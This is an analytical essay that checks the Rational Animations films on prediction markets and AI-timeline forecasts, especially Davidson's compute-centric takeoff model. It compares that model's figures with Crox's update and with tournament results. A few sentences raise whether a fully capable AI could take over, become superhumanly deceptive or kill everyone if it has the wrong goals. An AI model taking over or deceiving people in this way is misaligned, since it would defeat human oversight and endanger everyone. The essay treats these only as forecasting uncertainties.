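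For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week from closing, the power was 1.83. A price of 70 cents means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.83 gives 4.7, a probability of about 83%. The same calculation with Le's other estimates gives these probabilities for a 70-cent share on Kalshi:

| Subject | 12–24 hours before closing | 2–7 days before | More than a month before |
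|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Weather | 68% | 73% | 76% |

These figures leave out a second term in Le's model, which allows for a general lean towards Yes or No. The large number of trades also makes them look more certain than they are, because thousands of trades can depend on one election. Le estimates that about half of the variation in the powers is noise. The finding that political prices are too close to 50% is better supported, because it also appears on Polymarket.

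At racetracks, bets on outsiders have long lost more than bets on favourites, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades. Shares bought at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar if held until the market resolved, so a price like the one in Writer's example was close to fair. Shares bought for less than 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar.

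But the loss on cheap shares depends on how markets are weighted and grouped. It falls to 6 cents if every market has equal weight, and becomes a gain of 4 cents if related markets, such as those on each candidate in an election, are first combined into one event. The 19-cent figure is also uncertain enough that the true value could be zero. A single calibration graph for a whole site averages over these differences.

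### AI forecasters

Language models now make forecasts too, and researchers score them the same way. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reprints 2024 Brier scores from ForecastBench, a set of questions about real events. Superforecasters scored 0.096, members of the public 0.121, and the best language model without access to human forecasts 0.136. Those models are several generations old, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones.

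Testing newer models quickly is difficult because they may have seen the answer to any question that has already resolved. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared each model's forecasts with Manifold prices on the last day covered by the model's training data, so that neither could reflect later news. If nobody had yet bet on a question, it used the market's opening price, which is 50% by default and very easy to beat. The test Epoch AI describes in *BTF-3* lets models do research, but only in a stored copy of the internet from before the answer was known.

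### The sponsorship and the "silly" recruits

The film was openly an advertisement of sorts. Writer had proposed a sponsorship to Manifold, and the film announces it "for the hefty price of 15 Mana". He wanted to refer more new users to Manifold than anyone else by 2024, especially a user called Memestiny. The script gives this as the most important reason for the film's existence and includes a request to join through his link. The "hefty" price and the stated reason are jokes, and 15 Mana is a trivial amount, but the referral contest was real. The film contains no evidence unfavourable to Manifold apart from the caveat about quiet markets.

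On LessWrong, a commenter on Rational Animations' post warned Writer not to be surprised "when the users you get are silly". Another replied that silly users do no lasting harm, because they lose Mana and their bets then count for less. They cited the rush of bets in 2023 that LK-99, a newly announced material, was a room-temperature superconductor. The people who bet against it took the enthusiasts' points. The first commenter answered that this takes time. Reckless players often lead a poker tournament in its first days, they said, and someone who makes one bet a week might need years to lose their influence.

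Writer replied that Manifold displayed the total profit of the users he had referred, then 13,063 Mana, and argued that a rising total would mean they were betting well. A commenter asked what the average trader's profit was. The question was fair because Manifold was adding Mana to its markets at the time, so even an average trader could come out ahead. One big winner among many losers could also produce a positive total. Writer's figure is some evidence that the users he referred weren't terrible bettors, but it doesn't show that they made prices more accurate.

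### Regulation and growth since 2023

Writer said regulation made it very hard to start a real-money market, which was reasonable at the time. Polymarket had settled with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for $1.4 million in early 2022. Kalshi was legal, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/17/22* (2022), it needed the CFTC's permission for every new market and was still waiting to hear whether it could offer one on that year's midterm elections.

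By 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket were trading billions of dollars a month, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026). Manifold had also moved towards cash for a time, and in April 2025 it was advertising "sweepstakes" markets with cash prizes alongside its ordinary ones.

Much of the new money goes on sport, which made up 67% of Kalshi's trades up to the end of 2025 in Le's data and 37% of the money spent on Polymarket in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's. Bookmakers already publish odds on the same games. *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks* (Cotti, 2026) compared Kalshi with the bookmaker DraftKings on 285 American football games and found Kalshi only slightly more accurate.

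The growth in sports betting has also changed the argument over regulation. Servan-Schreiber complains that people justify spreading gambling into every human activity, in the name of public benefit, by claiming that forecasts need real stakes. If play money forecasts as well as real money, as he believes, the public can have the probabilities without the gambling. Writer made his case for internet points when the law left few alternatives, but it has become an argument against the real-money markets that followed.

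## The videos on when advanced AI will arrive

Several Rational Animations videos discuss when AI will match human abilities, a date nobody can check yet. One of them, *Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)*, came out in 2022. According to its description, AI may continue a long trend of "super-exponential" economic growth and lead within a few decades to a stable, galaxy-scale civilisation or to doom.

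In exponential growth an economy doubles at regular intervals, while in super-exponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 20 years and each later one took half as long as the last, the economy would double infinitely many times within 40 years. That is impossible, so such a trend must end at some point, but nobody can tell when from the trend alone.

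Rational Animations released *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* on 2 May 2025. The channel made the video with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI. According to its description, the video extends current trends from today's chatbots to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. In this scenario, the AGI then improves itself until it is "God-like" and threatens humanity's existence.

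Neither description gives a probability. This omission matters more for the ControlAI film because its conclusion depends on several steps in a row. If there were four steps, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be about 41%. A trend in AI ability also doesn't show what a very capable AI would do.

### Cotra's estimates and Davidson's model

The channel has also covered the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used "biological anchors" to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, Cotra made five guesses at how much computation it would take to train such an AI, and averaged them, weighted by plausibility. Some started from the human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan. Another counted all the computation in animal brains over the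 whole of evolution. She then estimated how fast training runs were growing and how fast better algorithms were making them more efficient, and worked out when a run would be big enough. Her median was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The channel's 2025 script mentions her work in passing, without giving her dates or probabilities.

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added the effects of AI on investment and on AI research itself. Rational Animations' *When will AI automate all mental work, and how fast?* (2025) covers his model and gives probabilities.

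Liu and Writer call the model's two milestones 20%-AI and 100%-AI, meaning AI that could "readily" automate 20% or 100% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the switch profitably, and within a year if they made it a priority. AI could therefore reach 100% before it had replaced many workers. Davidson guesses in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about the draft report, that actual use would take about ten years to spread from 20% to over 95% of tasks, even if AI's abilities took only three years.

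Davidson measures the gap between the milestones in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess is that 100%-AI needs 10,000 times as much as 20%-AI, but he allows for anything from 10 times to 100 million times. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which makes about 90,000 times. He also draws on the finding that people with 10% bigger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average. In an extrapolation he calls heroic, a brain ten times as big would add about 120 points, and an AI model ten times as big would need roughly 100 times the training computation.

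He also estimates the total, with a median of 10^36 operations using the algorithms of 2020. Liu and Writer explain that to finish even a run of 10^34 operations by now, the top supercomputer of 2022 would have had to start in the Jurassic period.

Three things increase effective compute: more spending on chips, better chips for the money, and better algorithms. Davidson assumes that once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, businesses and governments "wake up" to its potential and invest much faster. AI also begins to do some of the research. To estimate how much this helps, he uses a standard formula from economics called a CES production function, which the film names but doesn't explain. In a simplified version, AI does a share x of the tasks, A is AI's output per task, H is people's output per task, and total output is

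Y = (x·A^ρ + (1 − x)·H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Davidson guesses that it is −0.5, which means extra work doesn't make up for a shortage very well. Suppose AI takes on half of the tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, so H doubles. If AI keeps pace with them, total output doubles too. If AI could do unlimited amounts of its half, total output would be at most eight times as high, because people's half would limit it. When AI does 20% of the tasks, total output is between 1.25 and 2 times as high as before.

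Davidson doesn't know the right value for any of these inputs, so he ran 10,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. 100%-AI arrived by 2043 in half of them. Liu and Writer report this median, along with a 10% chance that 100%-AI arrives before 2030 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2100. They give a median of about three years for takeoff, the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, with a 10% chance that it takes less than 10 months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 12 years.

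### Checking the film against the report

A viewer who puts together the film's two main numbers, 10,000 times and three years, will conclude that effective compute must grow about 21 times a year. But the two numbers come from different calculations, as the steps in Davidson's report show:

| Calculation | Gap | Takeoff | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimate without help from AI | 10,000 times | 8 years | 3.2 times |
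| Full model with AI's help, best-guess inputs | 10,000 times | 5 years | 6.3 times |
| Medians of the random simulations | about 2,000 times | 3 years | about 13 times |
| The film's two headline numbers | 10,000 times | 3 years | about 21 times |

The median gap in the simulations is smaller because Davidson redrew any set of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, and these sets tended to have big gaps. Takeoff is also faster because some simulations make AI research easier to automate than other work. Even the third row is only a rough guide, since the median gap and the median takeoff needn't come from the same simulation. Davidson's abstract also pairs these two numbers, so the pairing didn't originate with the film.

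Liu and Writer go further than the report in saying it is very hard to find realistic inputs that don't lead to AI capable of any cognitive task by around 2060. They also call it "very unlikely" that world-changing AI is more than a few decades away, if current methods can produce it. Yet in a fifth of Davidson's simulations, 100%-AI arrives only after 2070.

Their claim may come from changing the inputs by hand. With Davidson's best guesses, the date is 2044. With a requirement a thousand times higher, it moves only to 2050, because he also widens the gap to a factor of a million. AI then starts helping with research long before it can do everything. Davidson wrote only that it was "harder than I thought" to avoid AGI by 2060. He thought avoiding it would probably take both a very high requirement and a narrow gap.

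The film opens with the question of how long we have until AI can take over the world. Davidson thinks 100%-AI could very likely take over if it wanted to. But he lists things his model can't predict directly, including whether AI becomes superhuman at deception and whether it kills everyone if it has the wrong goals.

Some of the film's other errors matter less. Liu and Writer say the 10^36 figure could be off by a factor of 1,000 either way, but then give the low end as 10^34 instead of 10^33. They also say the figure assumes 2022 algorithms when it assumes 2020 ones, a difference of less than a factor of two at Davidson's rate of progress. Viewers could be misled more when the film at one point says "all human labor" where Davidson means cognitive work. He counts the thinking a plumber does, but not the physical work.

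### A forecast two years out of date

The film came out almost two years after Davidson's report. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) revises Davidson's model and gives a much earlier date for full automation. It probably predates the film, since it treats OpenAI's o4 model as still to come. Crox replaced Davidson's inputs with newer measurements from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. This change alone moved the date from around 2040 to late 2034.

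Crox then assumed that the best AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 operations. After allowing for limits on spending, he arrived at an average date of 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035. The 2.5% figure is largely a guess, but the growth figures are based on data. The earliest scenario is almost certainly wrong, since AI has not automated the whole economy in 2026.

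Davidson commented on Crox's draft, so he knew of the update, but it is unclear whether he agreed with it. He now works at the research organisation Forethought. His website lists the step from human-level to superintelligent AI among his main subjects but gives no date for either. His report had already shown that lowering the median requirement to about 10^31 operations moved the median date from 2043 to 2033. By 2022, Cotra had also moved her estimate to 2040.

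Most other forecasts available in spring 2025 were earlier than the film's median. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, whose author was sceptical. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 for AI that outperforms human programmers. A writer at Epoch AI expected the full automation of remote work to take about 20 years, which was closer to the film's forecast. The film's 10% chance of arrival before 2030 was low by the standards of people who followed AI closely. Liu and Writer also gave the report's date without mentioning that newer data had changed it.

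Most forecasts have moved earlier since then. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it for coding. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. These milestones cover fewer tasks than Davidson's 100%-AI, so they should come earlier.

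### How much AI speeds up AI research

Davidson's model gave late dates for advanced AI mostly because he and Cotra underestimated human progress on algorithms. Astral Codex Ten notes that both assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which was by then an easy task with less room for improvement than the most advanced AI.

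How much AI has sped up AI research is less clear. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that this feedback had barely begun to have an effect. Five months later, Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, cited Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code and had become a key contributor to its own improvement, but he found such evidence less decisive than it first looks.

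Under Davidson's formula, AI could write most of the code without making research much faster. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the researcher finishes the same work only 1.6 times as fast. Wiblin adds that staff spend less of their time programming as AI does more of it, and that messier parts of research could lag by many years.

Even how much AI speeds up programming is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which employees' average estimate was 4 times. METR, which tests AI systems, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study, but thought these figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo estimated 2 times.

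These numbers support the mechanism in Davidson's model, but they don't show that it is already as strong as the model needs for a three-year takeoff.

### Whether a model beats a guess

Liu and Writer acknowledge that a model is only as good as its assumptions, but they cite the channel's earlier videos, which claim that using a model usually beats guessing without one. Models have a mixed record of forecasting AI so far.

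In 2020 forecasters on Metaculus thought AGI was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, while Cotra's model gave a date around 2050. If AGI arrives within the next decade or so, Cotra will have been closer. By 2023 Metaculus had the earlier date. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the Metaculus date for a demanding form of AGI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, while Davidson's report, published at about the same time, gave 2043.

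People can also find and correct a model's mistakes. Crox could replace a growth rate and rerun Davidson's calculation, which would be impossible with a bare guess of 2057. But a detailed model can look more certain than it is. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that it was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important inputs such as algorithmic progress.

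Metaculus's forecast has also moved later. By February 2026 the median was 2033, about two years later than it had been a year earlier, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found it still at February 2033 that September. The long run of changes toward earlier dates up to 2023 suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly, because forecasters who expect their date to keep moving earlier should move it at once. A large change after surprising news, however, isn't necessarily a mistake.

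The Metaculus date is also for a different milestone from Davidson's. The question requires robotic skills, such as assembling a car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date until after AI had mastered office work. But 80,000 Hours points out that an AI could meet the definition without being able to manage long projects or make scientific discoveries.

### Whether forecasting skill carries over to AI

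Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months, mostly about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, tested them on longer-term questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while experts gave 3%. Superforecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe of any kind by then at 9%, and experts put it at 20%. According to the same page, the participants debated their differences, but few changed their minds.

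Some of the tournament's short-range questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
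| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters missed by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios under Bayes' rule would give a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depend on how fast language models improved, so the evidence is much weaker, perhaps closer to the 3 to 1 that a typical single question provides.

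Experts' better results on AI may also partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which happened to be right on AI. On the climate questions, experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off than superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

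Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules, such as extending the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This somewhat supports the film's case for models, though these rules were far simpler than Davidson's model.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. A good record on short-range questions therefore gives little reason to prefer the 0.38% estimate to the 3% one, or the reverse.

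### Bets on distant and catastrophic events

Waiting for the outcome would hardly help either. Nobody will be left to update if humanity dies out, and survival to 2100 would barely favor one forecast over the other. Someone who said 0.38% will have given survival a probability of 99.62%, and someone who said 3% will have given it 97%, a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

A prediction market has the same problem, and its traders would also have to wait a long time for a payout. A share that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its owner, so even a trader who thinks extinction is likely has no reason to buy one. A low price therefore wouldn't show that traders think the risk is low. Metaculus doesn't require money, but a forecaster who expects extinction still can't expect to collect the points.

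People can also reverse the bet, so that the sceptic pays first and the pessimist repays the money later if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, someone who puts the risk at 3% should be willing to repay up to $103.09 for every $100 received. At 0.38%, the figure is $100.38. The $2.71 difference would have to be distinguishable from the effects of more than seventy years of interest, inflation and the risk that either party fails to pay.

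Another approach is to score forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts. In the tournament, those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. But forecasters can score well this way by knowing what others believe, even if those beliefs are wrong.

Questions about AI's arrival are easier to settle, provided people agree on what counts. One question in the tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will depend on one person's judgment, but both groups should be able to check their forecasts against it.
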